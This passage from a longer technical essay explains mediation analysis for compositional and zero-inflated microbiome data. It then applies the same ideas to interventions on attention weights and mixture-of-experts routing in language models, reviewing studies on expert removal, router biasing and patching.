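In studies of gut bacteria, statisticians have had to deal with zeros and a fixed total together. A diet or drug changes the mix of bacteria, which may in turn affect health. Researchers measure the mix as the share of DNA sequences, or "reads", that belong to each taxon, a group of related organisms such as a genus. Wu, O'Malley and colleagues (2022) report in *MarZIC* that more than half of these shares are zero in many datasets, and sometimes 80% or more.

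Sohn and Li (2019), in *Compositional mediation analysis for microbiome studies*, proposed a model for positive shares and used it to study whether fat intake affects body mass index through gut bacteria. Leaving out random variation and other covariates, the treatment multiplies each share mⱼ by a factor cⱼ, after which the shares are rescaled to sum to one:

mⱼ(x₁) = cⱼmⱼ(x₀) / (c₁m₁(x₀) + … + cₙmₙ(x₀))

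The outcome depends on the logarithms of the shares:

Y = β₀ + β₁X + b₁ log m₁ + … + bₙ log mₙ, with b₁ + … + bₙ = 0

Because the coefficients sum to zero, only ratios between shares affect the outcome. The rescaling subtracts the same constant from every logarithm, so it cancels. For a treatment coded as 0 or 1, the indirect effect is

b₁ log c₁ + … + bₙ log cₙ

In this version, the treatment and the shares don't interact, so the pure and total indirect effects are equal.

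Adding a bias of log cⱼ to each attention score changes the weights exactly as the first equation describes. In the running example, going from the base row to the changed row multiplies the weights by 1/3, 1 and 5.

The outcome equation fits attention less well, because a head's output is linear in the weights, not their logarithms. The coefficients that match the head for very small changes are the earlier slopes per unit of score, −1.08, 0.36 and 0.72, which sum to zero as the model requires. For the full change of row, they predict an indirect effect of 2.3, but the exact effect is 3.6.

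The total effect is also easier to interpret than its parts. If we double every cⱼ, the shares and the total effect stay the same, but each term bⱼ log cⱼ changes. Kartiosuo, Nevalainen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hypothesis-driven mediation analysis for compositional data* that Sohn and Li compare taxa with a chosen reference taxon. Kartiosuo and colleagues argue that an indirect effect cannot be defined for a single share because the shares have a fixed sum. They instead define effects for isometric log-ratios, which they change in sequence so that the effects add up to the total effect. The researcher has to choose beforehand which groups of taxa to compare, based on biological knowledge.

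All of these models need positive shares. *Microbiome mediation analysis* (Jiang and Li, 2026) compares 13 methods, and the six that use log-ratios all add a "pseudocount", usually 0.5, to counts of zero. The share this represents depends on how many reads the laboratory obtained. In a mouse study that Wu and colleagues use, this number ranged from 31,607 to 911,652 per sample, so half a read is a share of 0.000016 in the sample with the fewest reads and 0.00000055 in the one with the most. The logarithms of the shares for a bacterium absent from both samples would differ by 3.4 for purely technical reasons.

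### Modelling presence and amount

MarZIC, the method of Wu and colleagues, keeps the zeros. (Jiang and Li describe it as using log-ratios, but its equations use the untransformed shares.) It analyses one taxon at a time. If M is the taxon's share and P is 1 when the taxon is present and 0 when it is absent, the outcome is

Y = β₀ + β₁M + β₂P + β₃X + β₄XP + β₅XM + random error

The share is zero with probability Δ. Otherwise it follows a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for numbers between 0 and 1, with mean μ. The treatment can change both Δ and μ:

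log(Δ / (1 − Δ)) = γ₀ + γ₁X

log(μ / (1 − μ)) = α₀ + α₁X

The indirect effect then splits into two parts:

amount effect = (β₁ + β₅x₁) × (average share under x₁ − average share under x₀)

presence effect = (β₂ + β₄x₁) × (Δ under x₀ − Δ under x₁)

Their sum is a total indirect effect, because the treatment is at its changed value, x₁, throughout.

The name "amount effect" can mislead, because the average share includes the zeros. Suppose a treatment makes a taxon present in 80% of patients instead of 50%, but its share is always 0.1 when it is present. The average share rises from 0.05 to 0.08. If β₁ is 10, β₂ is 2 and there are no interactions, the amount effect is 0.3 and the presence effect is 0.6, although only presence has changed. The presence effect covers only the jump in the outcome from the taxon being present at any nonzero share.

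Analysing one taxon at a time also requires a rule for redistributing its share among the others. Wu and colleagues derive theirs from a model without zeros in which the shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, which generalizes the beta distribution to several shares. If the outcome is a weighted sum of the shares, the coefficient from analysing taxon j alone is its coefficient in that sum minus the average of the other taxa's coefficients, weighted by their mean shares. Masking redistributes the share in the same way. With the base row of the running example as the mean shares, the first token's coefficient is 1 − 5.5 = −4.5, so removing its share of 0.6 raises the output by 2.7, as masking did.

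To interpret the results causally, Wu and colleagues assume sequential ignorability, meaning no unmeasured confounding of the treatment or the taxon's share.

MarZIC also allows for false zeros, which occur when a taxon is present but too rare to detect. The model assumes that a sample with L reads records a zero whenever the taxon's true share, M, is below 1/L. An observed zero could then mean a true absence or any share below 1/L, and the estimation averages over these possibilities.

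Ahn, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Zero-Inflated Beta Mixture Model for Marginal Mediation Analysis*, replace the single beta distribution with a mixture of several. This suits a taxon that is usually either rare or abundant and seldom in between. The average share becomes

(1 − Δ) × (ψ₁μ₁ + … + ψₖμₖ)

where ψᵢ is the proportion of positive shares that come from component i, and μᵢ is the mean of that component. The outcome equation, the split into two effects and the causal assumptions are the same as in MarZIC. An iterative algorithm estimates which component each observation belongs to, but the researcher has to specify the number of components in advance.

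### How well the zero models work

In simulations, both groups compared their models with a standard mediation method by Imai, Keele and Tingley that doesn't model zeros. Each row of the table averages over 100 simulated datasets. Coverage is the percentage of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect.

| Model and simulated data | False zeros, share of all values | True indirect effect | Zero model (coverage) | Standard method (coverage) |
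|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarZIC, rare taxon | about 30% | 0.65 | 0.63 (96%) | 0.10 (9%) |
| MarZIC, common taxon | none | 9.85 | 9.61 (95%) | 9.20 (94%) |
| Mixture, three components | 18% | 0.29 | 0.25 (95%) | −0.26 (29%) |
| Mixture, two components | 39% | 0.39 | 0.42 (95%) | −0.14 (79%) |

In the three-component simulation, the true amount effect was −0.28 and the true presence effect was 0.57. The mixture model estimated them at −0.27 and 0.53, while the standard method got the sign of their total wrong. This is a good reason to separate the two effects when they have opposite signs.

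But the standard method did almost as well as MarZIC in the only simulation without false zeros, so much of the zero models' advantage probably comes from handling detection failures. The evidence isn't conclusive, though. The presence effect made up only 0.55 of the 9.85 in that simulation, so ignoring it couldn't do much harm.

Both groups also tested whether their models could find the true mediators among many taxa, and compared them with Sohn and Li's method. The target was that at least 80% of the taxa a method identified would be true mediators. MarZIC met this target with 10 to 500 taxa. For amount effects, it found 99% of the true mediators among 10 taxa and 77.5% among 500. Sohn and Li's method found nearly all of the true mediators with up to 100 taxa, but only 39% to 52% of the taxa it identified were correct, and it produced no results with 300 or more. In the mixture model's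 tests, the mixture model also met the target, but only 12% to 20% of the taxa that Sohn and Li's method identified were correct.

These comparisons favour the zero models, because the simulated outcome depended on the shares themselves and on presence, as the zero models assume. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains part of the difference. Data whose outcome depends on log-ratios would be a fairer test of Sohn and Li's method.

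Ahn and colleagues didn't compare the mixture model with MarZIC in simulations, but both groups analysed the same experiment, in which 10 of 24 mice received a probiotic and the outcome was abnormal cell growth in the colon. MarZIC found two significant mediators and the mixture model found ten. Ahn and colleagues suggest that their model may be more sensitive. But nobody knows which bacteria are true mediators in these mice, so the longer list could also contain more false positives.

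### Selection and strength in a network

None of these papers applies its model to transformer weights. Their distinction between presence and amount carries over to mixture-of-experts layers, where an input can change both which experts run and how strongly each one contributes, but applying their formulas to these layers takes more care.

In MarZIC, the presence effect is a jump in the outcome at zero. A mixture-of-experts layer multiplies each expert's output by its gate weight, so an expert with a tiny gate weight has almost the same effect on the layer's output as one that doesn't run. If an expert with an output of 10 goes from a gate weight of 0 to 0.4, it adds 4 to the layer's output. Under MarZIC's formula, all 4 would count as an amount effect, even though the expert contributed only because the router selected it. The jump described earlier occurs in the gate weight as the router's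 scores change, not in the output as the gate weight changes.

Jiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Zero-inflated Mixture Mediators*, use a model that is closer to how a router works. They studied the strength of connections between brain regions in 8,749 children, where about 30% of the values were zero. They write the mediator as

M = B × Mᵖ

where B is 1 if a connection exists and 0 if not, and Mᵖ is its strength when it exists. Presence therefore comes before amount, just as the router selects an expert before the layer applies its gate weight.

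However, their presence effect changes B while holding M, not Mᵖ, at its old value. If a connection was absent before, the effect compares "absent" with "present at a strength of zero", a combination that can't occur in their model. A regression can still produce a number for it by extrapolating. In a mixture-of-experts layer, running an expert with a gate weight of zero doesn't change the layer's output, so this presence effect would again be zero.

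For a network, it makes more sense to swap the selection and the underlying strengths between runs. This is easiest in models like OLMoE that use router scores directly as gate weights, because every expert has a score even when it doesn't run. Suppose four experts have fixed outputs of 1, 4, 10 and 2, and the two with the highest router scores run. The scores are (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) in the base run and (0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1) in the changed run.

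| Experts that run | Scores from | Gate weights | Layer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (base) | Base run | 0.4, 0.3, 0, 0 | 1.6 |
| 1 and 3 (changed) | Base run | 0.4, 0, 0.2, 0 | 2.4 |
| 1 and 2 (base) | Changed run | 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 and 3 (changed) | Changed run | 0.3, 0, 0.4, 0 | 4.3 |

The full change in gate weights raises the output by 2.7. If we change the selection first, selection accounts for +0.8 and strength for +1.9. If we change the strengths first, strength accounts for −0.5 and selection for +3.2. The two effects interact, as weights and values do, so we should report both orders. In models that rescale the selected weights, we also have to rescale them again after each swap.

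We can do these calculations by running all four combinations for each pair of prompts and averaging the results, without a beta distribution, a detection limit or a regression. The statistical models would be useful only if we couldn't intervene, for example if a company published a log of gate weights and outputs but not the model.

Even then, the assumptions would be hard to satisfy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data*, face a similar difficulty in a study of 97 leukaemia patients. More intensive chemotherapy (the treatment) leads doctors to prescribe more antibiotics, which affect both the gut bacteria (the mediator) and the risk of infection (the outcome). The treatment therefore changes a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. To deal with this, they estimate interventional effects, which use random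 draws of the mediator.

In a transformer, the token's vector is a confounder like antibiotic use in the leukaemia study. The input changes it, and it determines the gate weights while also affecting the output through other routes. Antibiotic use is a yes-or-no variable, but a token's vector has thousands of numbers, and even recording all of them wouldn't solve the problem. Jiang and Li list positivity among the assumptions of mediation analysis, which means that different values of the mediator must be possible for the same values of the covariates. But a router normally produces only one gate vector from a given token vector. Once we hold the token's vector fixed to remove the confounding, the gate weights in the log no longer vary, so we can't estimate their effect.

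## Intervening on which experts run and how strongly

An intervention can separate the effect of the gate weights from the effect of the token's vector, which a log of gate weights can't do, because a program can overwrite the router's output without changing the vector.

### Three channels

An expert layer's output is the sum of gᵢEᵢ(x) over the experts that run, where gᵢ is expert i's routing weight and Eᵢ(x) is its output for the token's vector x. A change of input can affect this sum through three channels: selection (which experts run), weighting (gᵢ), and computation (Eᵢ(x)). The earlier split into presence and amount covered the first two and held the experts' outputs fixed. Including computation raises the number of combinations to test for a pair of runs from four to eight, and the three channels can be changed in six different orders.

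Most patches change more than one channel:

| Intervention on one layer | Selection | Weighting | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the layer's whole output from another run | changes | changes | changes |
| Insert the gate vector from another run | changes | changes | same |
| Replace one active expert with an inactive one | changes | changes | same |
| Add a bias to one router score | changes if the bias is large enough | changes | same |
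| Insert the experts' outputs from another run, keeping the gate vector | same | same | changes |
| Remove an expert without rescaling | one expert drops out | same for the rest | same |

The table describes only the layer where the intervention takes place. In later layers, all three channels can change in response.

The computation channel is hard to isolate because two inputs may use different experts. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) splits the change in a dense feed-forward network's output between two internal vectors. In a mixture-of-experts layer, each expert has its own pair of vectors, so the paper leaves this split undefined and proposes no substitute. Patching the layer's whole output still works, since the layer adds that output to the residual stream as a dense layer would. We can also run the same expert on both inputs, even if the router selected it for only one of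 them.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, offer another way to isolate the experts' computation from the routing. The router scores are a linear function of the token's vector, so the vector splits exactly into a part that determines the scores and a perpendicular part that doesn't affect them. Swapping only the perpendicular part between runs changes what the experts compute but not which ones run or how strongly. The swap has to come after the layer's normalization, which could otherwise rescale the router scores. Swapping only the other part isolates routing less cleanly, because the experts' outputs depend on both parts.

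### Three ways to remove an expert

Suppose the router gives four experts shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the first two run, and the model uses the shares directly as gate weights. If the experts' outputs are 1, 4, 10 and 2, the layer's output is 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7. The effect of removing the first expert depends on what happens to the others:

| Method of removal | Gate weights | Output | Question it answers |
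|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed routing, no rescaling | 0, 0.3, 0, 0 | 1.2 | How much did the first expert contribute to this run? |
| Fixed routing with renormalization | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 4.0 | What would the layer do if the second expert had all the weight? |
| Rerouting with rescaling | 0, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 6.0 | What would the layer do if the first expert were unavailable and the router chose a replacement? |

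The first method lowers the output by 0.5, while the second and third raise it by 2.3 and 4.3. The first corresponds to zeroing an attention weight, and the second to masking one. The third also brings in the output of an expert that had no influence on the original run.

Some of the increase comes from rescaling, because the original weights summed to 0.8 and the new ones sum to 1. This model doesn't rescale its selected weights, so if we blocked the first expert after the router's softmax and let the model reroute, the weights would be (0, 0.3, 0.15, 0) and the output 2.7. If we blocked the expert before the softmax, the other experts' shares would grow, giving weights of (0, 0.6, 0.3, 0) and an output of 5.4. In a model that does rescale its selected weights, the original weights would be (0.625, 0.375, 0, 0) and the original output 2.1, and rerouting would give 6.0 wherever we blocked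 the expert. "We let the router choose a replacement" is therefore an incomplete description of an experiment, because the result also depends on whether the model rescales its selected weights and, if it doesn't, on where the expert was blocked.

Fixed routing suits attribution, which concerns the computation that took place. Rerouting suits predictions about deleting an expert from the model, for instance to save memory. Renormalization without a replacement expert is harder to justify for those predictions, because a layer built to run two experts never runs only one.

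In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) used both fixed routing and rerouting on small models of 76 to 84 million parameters, with 1,024 very simple experts per layer. The router places tokens and experts in a shared space and selects the experts whose directions are closest to the token's.

Setting the weights inside an expert to zero keeps the routing fixed, because the router still selects the expert but the expert produces nothing. In one prompt about a patient's diagnosis, this lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. Setting an expert's similarity to the token to minus infinity instead makes the router send the token to other experts. Blocking one expert associated with words about time in this way lowered the probability of such words by 33.7%, and blocking a geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic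 words by 23.2%. The reported results for the two interventions come from different experts, so they don't show which intervention has the larger effect.

Blocking a random expert changed nothing, which Ternovtsii and Bilak take as evidence that the effects are selective. But a layer runs only about a dozen of its 1,024 experts for each token, so a random expert would rarely have run anyway. Blocking a random one of the experts that did run would have been a fairer control.

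Shared experts also affect the result of a removal, since they run regardless of which experts the router picks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, blocked the ten most important experts and tested the models on geographic facts. The score, which measures how highly the model ranks the right answer, fell by 43% in Qwen1.5-MoE and by 76% in OLMoE. They attribute Qwen's smaller drop to its shared experts and greater depth. But the shared experts can't do the task by themselves. When only they ran, the right answer was among Qwen's top ten predictions 3% of the time, compared with 85% normally.

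### Restoring one expert at a time

If patching an expert layer restores a correct answer, the improvement might come from one expert or from several together. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which runs 8 of 128 experts per layer, and Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of 8.

Their prompts are beginnings of factual statements, such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". The output is the logit of the true answer, "Virginia", minus the logit of a false one, "Milan". For the base run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("Virginia State Route 33") at the start of the model, which makes the true answer less likely. The other run is clean. The experiment then has two stages:

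1. Insert a layer's clean output into the noised run at the last token of the prompt, and measure how much the logit difference rises. Lu and colleagues call this the rescue.
2. In the layer with the largest rescue, insert the clean contribution of a single expert.

An expert's contribution is the layer's output minus what the output would be without that expert, under fixed routing and with no rescaling. This is gₑEₑ(x), or zero if the expert didn't run. The patch adds the difference between the two runs to the noised layer output:

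patch for expert e = gₑEₑ(x) in the clean run − gₑEₑ(x) in the noised run

The patch therefore combines all three channels for one expert. If the expert ran only in the clean run, the patch adds the expert's whole contribution. If the expert ran in both runs, the patch corrects both its weight and its computation.

Lu and colleagues used 128 facts per model to choose the layer and the expert, and another 128 to test them. They considered only experts that ran on at least half of the first 128 facts, to avoid picking one that happened to do well once or twice. "Specificity" is the chosen expert's rescue minus the average rescue of other experts that ran in the same layer for the same prompt.

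| Result on the test facts | Qwen3-30B | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen layer | 44 | 19 |
| Rescue from the whole layer | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Chosen expert | 69 | 6 |
| Rescue from that expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Specificity | +0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, expert 69 accounts for 51.4% of the layer's mean rescue. The noise had lowered the logit difference by about 5.7, and the whole layer restores only 16% of that drop, so the expert restores 8%. The patch raised the probability of the true answer in 67% of cases but never made it the model's top prediction.

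The controls for Qwen3 are thorough. A large gate weight could explain the result, so Lu and colleagues compared expert 69 with the running expert whose gate weight was closest. Expert 69's advantage was 0.459. It shrank to 0.188 but remained clearly positive when they also scaled both patches to the same length. Inserting expert 69's patch from a different fact gave a rescue of −0.032, so the patch carries information about the particular fact. Expert 69 ranked first in all 25 combinations of data split and selection threshold.

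Even so, expert 69 was the most useful of the running experts in only 53 of 115 cases. Its average rescue also varied by type of fact, from 1.39 for places of work to 0.02 for genres, although these averages cover only five and seven facts, respectively.

In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other expert that ran, with a specificity of −0.175. Part of this negative score comes from the 45 of 128 test cases where the chosen expert didn't run in the clean version and usually contributed nothing. In the 83 cases where it did run, its specificity was −0.081, which is weaker evidence against it but still gives no reason to single it out.

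Patching both of the experts that Mixtral had selected in the clean run gave a rescue of 0.461, about the same as patching the whole layer. This mostly follows from the layer's output being the sum of its experts' contributions. To test whether the selected pair was special, Lu and colleagues compared it with random pairs from the eight experts, and its rescue was 0.303 higher. But patching an expert that runs in neither version of the prompt changes nothing, and nearly all of the random pairs contained at least one such expert.

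The better comparison uses only experts that ran in the clean or the noised version. In the 70 cases where this left other pairs to compare, the selected pair beat the average alternative by 0.176. Every alternative leaves out at least one expert from the clean run, so the result suggests that both experts in the pair contribute. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the two experts do anything together that they couldn't do separately.

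When the noised run is the base, the rescue is a pure indirect effect, so it doesn't show how much the model would lose without the expert.

### Biasing the router

To find out what an expert does on inputs where it would not normally run, we can raise its router score until top-k selection picks it. In a model that rescales, a score bias changes the selection only once, but it keeps raising the weight after that. In the four-expert example, a bias s multiplies the third expert's share by exp(s) relative to the others:

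| Bias on the third expert | Experts that run | Its gate weight | Layer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Just over 0.69 | 1 and 3 | 0.375 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 0.69 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | 0.94 | 9.5 |

More than half of the total increase comes after the selection has stopped changing.

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, studied paths that consist of one target expert in each of many layers. To build a path for religion, they ran words such as "prayer" and "scripture" through Qwen3-30B-A3B, recorded the highest-scoring expert in each layer, and took the most common one. They then added 8 to that expert's router score in layers 16 to 31 while the model generated text. The router still chose the other seven experts in each layer. As a control, they applied the same bias to a path of random experts.

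Paths for formats had the clearest effect. In Python, a colon can introduce a type, as in "total: int", while in "10:30" it separates hours from minutes. Athmaram and colleagues routed the Python colon along the path for clock times, this time in layers 8 to 39. The share of digits in the generated text rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% on the random path.

The religion path was built from Chinese words and tested on English ones, so the model couldn't raise the score by repeating the words used to build it. On 60 neutral prompts, the probability of English religion words was 7.1 times as high as on the random path, but still only 0.8%. The money path also raised the probability of money words without making them more frequent in the text. Of nine concepts, only religion and money responded strongly. The nature path lowered the probability of nature words and raised that of religion words.

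The difference between formats and concepts may come from the model conditioning on its own output. Biasing the router for only the first four generated tokens brought the share of digits to 60%, since each digit makes another more likely. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that religion words don't reinforce themselves this way.

They also argue that the bias changes only which experts run, because each expert still receives the same input. This holds in the first biased layer, but that layer's changed output becomes part of the next layer's input. With 16 biased layers, the computations of experts in later layers therefore change too.

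### Separating the choice of expert from its weight

Selection alone can't explain the effect, because raising the bias from 6 to 8 increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457 even though the target expert already ranked first in every biased layer at 6. The bias of 8 raised the target's gate weight to about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 for a naturally top-ranked expert in Qwen3.

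Athmaram and colleagues separated the two by forcing either the religion experts or random experts into the selection at a range of chosen weights. With the random experts, the probability of religion words never rose above its normal level. With the religion experts, it increased with the weight:

| Chosen weight | Weight after rescaling | Probability of religion words, relative to the unmodified model |
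|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.27 | 0.95 times |
| 0.42 | 0.55 | 3.45 times |

The paper concludes that an expert's identity determines the direction of the effect and its routing weight determines the size. The evidence for identity is good, since random experts matched for how often they run, or for the size of their output, also failed to reproduce the full effect. But at the lower weight, which is still about twice an equal share among eight experts, selecting the right experts had no detectable effect. The result at a weight of 0.42 is also uncertain, because its 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 9.8 times and the increase was not statistically significant on a second list of religion words.

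The results also depend on whether a model rescales its selected gate weights. OLMoE doesn't, so the same bias raised the total weight on the experts' outputs from about 0.4 to 0.98. Putting the colon on the clock-time path then had no effect on the share of digits. When Athmaram and colleagues rescaled the weights to keep OLMoE's usual total, the share rose from 4% to 28%, though only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. Without this correction, the comparison would have suggested that format paths don't work in OLMoE.

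Forcing an expert to run shows what effects it can have, but not what it contributes when the router selects it normally. In a separate test, Athmaram and colleagues removed one religion expert from one layer where the router had selected it without intervention. They compared this with removing another expert that had also run. Removing the religion expert lowered the probability of religion words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing the other expert, with a 95% interval from 0.62 points more to 0.04 points less. They call the result inconclusive, and other experts may have compensated for the removal.

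### Gentler changes to routing

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, used much smaller biases to improve a model's answers. They had found that models do better in languages whose tokens use the same middle-layer experts as English. Because this is only a correlation, they looked for experts that run much more often on English maths problems than on general English text, then promoted those experts while the model solved maths problems in ten other languages.

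Bandarkar and colleagues change an expert's router score before the softmax to keep the layer's weighted sum stable. Their "soft" version adds half a standard deviation of the layer's router scores to the expert's score, and their "hard" version raises it to just above the highest score in the layer. For example, in a layer that runs two experts and rescales their weights, a hard intervention on one expert gives it a weight of about 0.5 at most, whereas a fixed bias of 8 could push it close to 1.

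| Model | Promoted experts | Maths accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22 | 76.4% | 78.0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12 | 57.5% | 58.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9 | 68.9% | 71.5% |

Gains on medical questions were about one point. Promoting experts outside the middle layers made the models worse, and so did suppressing experts in any layer. These results support the idea that middle-layer routing limits performance in other languages. But Bandarkar and colleagues had to tune the threshold and the strength for each model, which may have inflated the gains. They also had no control that kept the gate weights fixed. A soft bias often applies to experts that would have run anyway, so some of the improvement may come from changing how strongly experts were weighted rather than which ones ran.

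An intervention can also replace the whole set of selected experts. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to maths problems and, for each token, compared the router's choice of eight experts with 32 other sets of eight. They drew these sets from the 32 highest-scoring experts and recomputed the gate weights for each set. They then measured the probability the model assigned to the next token in the correct solution.

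In the last layer of Qwen3-30B, the choice of experts hardly mattered for the 79% of tokens that the model predicted confidently. For the hardest 7%, the router's choice gave the correct token an average probability of 40%, while the best of the 33 expert sets gave it 61%. The router's choice was the best set for only 0.8% of these tokens, compared with 3% for a random pick.

The router's choice was still among the ten best sets for 37% of the hard tokens, slightly more than the 30% expected at random. The alternatives were random variations on that choice, so it makes sense that most of the best and worst sets were alternatives. Finding the best set also required knowing the correct token. However, Yoon and colleagues improved results on competition maths by retraining only the last layer's router, so the router can learn to make at least some of the better selections.

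Changes to several experts can also interfere with one another. Ternovtsii and Bilak steered their small models by moving a token's position towards a chosen expert. Steering towards the time expert raised the probability of time words by 567%. When they also steered towards a geographic expert in the same layer, the increase was only 41%. When the second expert was instead a number expert in a different layer, the increase was 513%. They explain that moving the token changes its similarity to every expert in that layer, so steering towards two experts in the same layer causes interference.

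### How earlier layers influence routing

A router score has causes in earlier layers, just as an attention score does. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, trace them in the same way that Chen and colleagues traced attention scores. The score of an expert is the dot product of a learned vector r with the layer's input, and that input is the sum of the token's initial vector and all earlier outputs, divided by a normalization factor. If we treat the factor as fixed, the score splits into one term per source:

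score = r · (token vector) + r · (attention outputs) + r · (expert outputs)

with each source first divided by the factor. The last two terms split further into single heads and single experts. Li and colleagues measure a source's influence by the variance of its contributions across experts, much as Chen and colleagues did across tokens.

In the four models studied, earlier expert layers usually influenced routing more than attention did, except in the first few layers. In OLMoE, expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4 stood out. Their influence lasted through many later layers and peaked around layer 6.

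Variance is only descriptive, so Li and colleagues also ran interventions. In one test, they removed a single expert's contributions to later router scores and counted how many places the top eight experts moved in the ranking. Removing expert 9 moved them far more than removing any other expert in layer 1. Across all layer 1 experts, the rank correlation between variance and movement was 0.58 to 0.71, depending on the later layer. Variance is therefore a useful guide, but it can't replace the intervention because it gives equal weight to contributions to experts with no chance of selection and contributions to those near the cut-off.

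In another test, Li and colleagues set one expert's output to zero and let the model continue. Removing expert 9 eliminated the unusual influence of both layer 1 and layer 4. Removing expert 14 left only a faint trace of layer 1's influence. Removing a comparison expert from layer 1 changed neither layer's influence. Li and colleagues conclude that expert 9 activates expert 14 and that the two then need each other to influence later routing. Removing expert 9 while holding routing fixed only in its own layer therefore still changes the routing in later layers.

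### When later layers choose different experts

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how much this later rerouting matters. They ran 158 multiple-choice questions through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which runs 8 of 256 experts per layer, and Gemma4-26B-A4B-it, which runs 8 of 128. The output they measured was the logit of the reference answer minus that of its strongest competitor.

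One experiment replaced an active expert with a high-scoring inactive one at the last token of the prompt, in one, two or three chosen layers. The model recomputed the gate weights by its usual rule, and the layers outside the chosen ones selected experts freely. The task was to predict the change in the output without running the edited model.

Gradients are poorly suited to estimating the effect of replacing one expert with another because they miss the resulting jump in the layer's output. Zhang and Wang's second-order correction also misses this jump because it assumes a smooth curve. Taking more steps doesn't help either. In Qwen, the average error on a subset of the edits was 0.0569 with both five and twenty steps.

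The new method adds an estimate of the switches to the one-step version of that correction:

prediction = second-order estimate + (response with free selection − response with frozen selection)

Both responses come from a simplified copy of the model. Xu and colleagues run the original prompt once and record the router scores and the outputs of candidate experts, including inactive ones. They also compute how a change in each layer's output would affect later router scores and the answer. They can then go through the layers in order, updating the scores, selecting the top k experts, and adding the recorded output of any newly selected expert. The frozen version keeps the original experts in later layers but lets their weights change.

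| Model and questions | Error, five-step second-order | Error, new method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 0.063 | 0.025 | 60% |
| Qwen, SuperGPQA | 0.050 | 0.019 | 63% |
| Qwen, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.033 | 0.013 | 62% |
| Gemma, MMLU-Pro | 0.114 | 0.060 | 47% |
| Gemma, SuperGPQA | 0.072 | 0.041 | 43% |
| Gemma, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.065 | 0.051 | 22% |

The method also helps to find influential combinations of replacements. Out of 32 pairs and triples per question, it identified 79% of the five with the largest effects in Qwen, compared with 63% for the five-step method. In Gemma it identified 83%, compared with 78%, a gain about the size of its standard error. Adding up the measured effects of single replacements identified 69% in Qwen and 77% in Gemma, so the replacements interact.

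For now, the method is more useful as an explanation than as a tool. On Qwen, it takes nearly two minutes of computation per question for the 32 combinations, whereas running the edited model on all of them takes about two seconds. The main results also use 32-bit arithmetic. In earlier measurements with bfloat16, the method reduced the error by only 6% in Qwen and 14% in Gemma.

The most informative experiment froze the expert selections in later layers of the real model. The five-step method then became almost exact, with its error falling from 0.055 to 0.0002 in Qwen and from 0.122 to 0.0014 in Gemma. Switches between experts were therefore the main source of its error. The effects kept most of their average size, at 91.2% of the original value in Qwen and 92.8% in Gemma.

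Xu and colleagues warn that the 7% to 9% figures are not mediated fractions, so they don't measure how much of the effect passes through later selection. In the terms used for Pearl's patient, the effect with free selection is the total effect, the effect with frozen selection is the direct effect, and their difference is the total indirect effect through later selection. The average size of this indirect effect was 0.058 in Qwen, or 54% of the average total effect of 0.108, and 0.123 in Gemma, or 31% of the average total effect of 0.401. Later selection made some effects larger and others smaller, so these shifts mostly cancelled out when Xu and colleagues compared average sizes.

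## Whether a large weight means a large effect

The first run of a model already produces its attention and gate weights, while interventions require extra runs. Using the weights in place of interventions therefore saves computation, but it assumes that the largest weights have the largest effects.

Under that assumption, the weights in one run predict which removals would have a large effect on the output. Whether they do is a separate question from whether weights are mediators. In the running example, the second token's weight is 0.3 in both runs, so it carries none of the row's indirect effect, but masking the token still changes the output.

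Whether a large weight means a large effect depends partly on the removal method. In the base run, the token with the largest weight has the largest effect under masking but the smallest under zeroing.

### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that people should not read attention weights as reasons for a prediction. Most of their models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and the model predicts from the average. None of the models were transformers. The tasks were text classification, question answering, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

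Their first test compared the attention weights with the gradient, which measures how steeply the prediction responds to each word while the weights stay fixed. The table shows the average Kendall correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. In the last column, a simple layer processes each word separately before the attention layer. Each range spans the values for the two classes.

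| Task | Recurrent network | Words processed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 |

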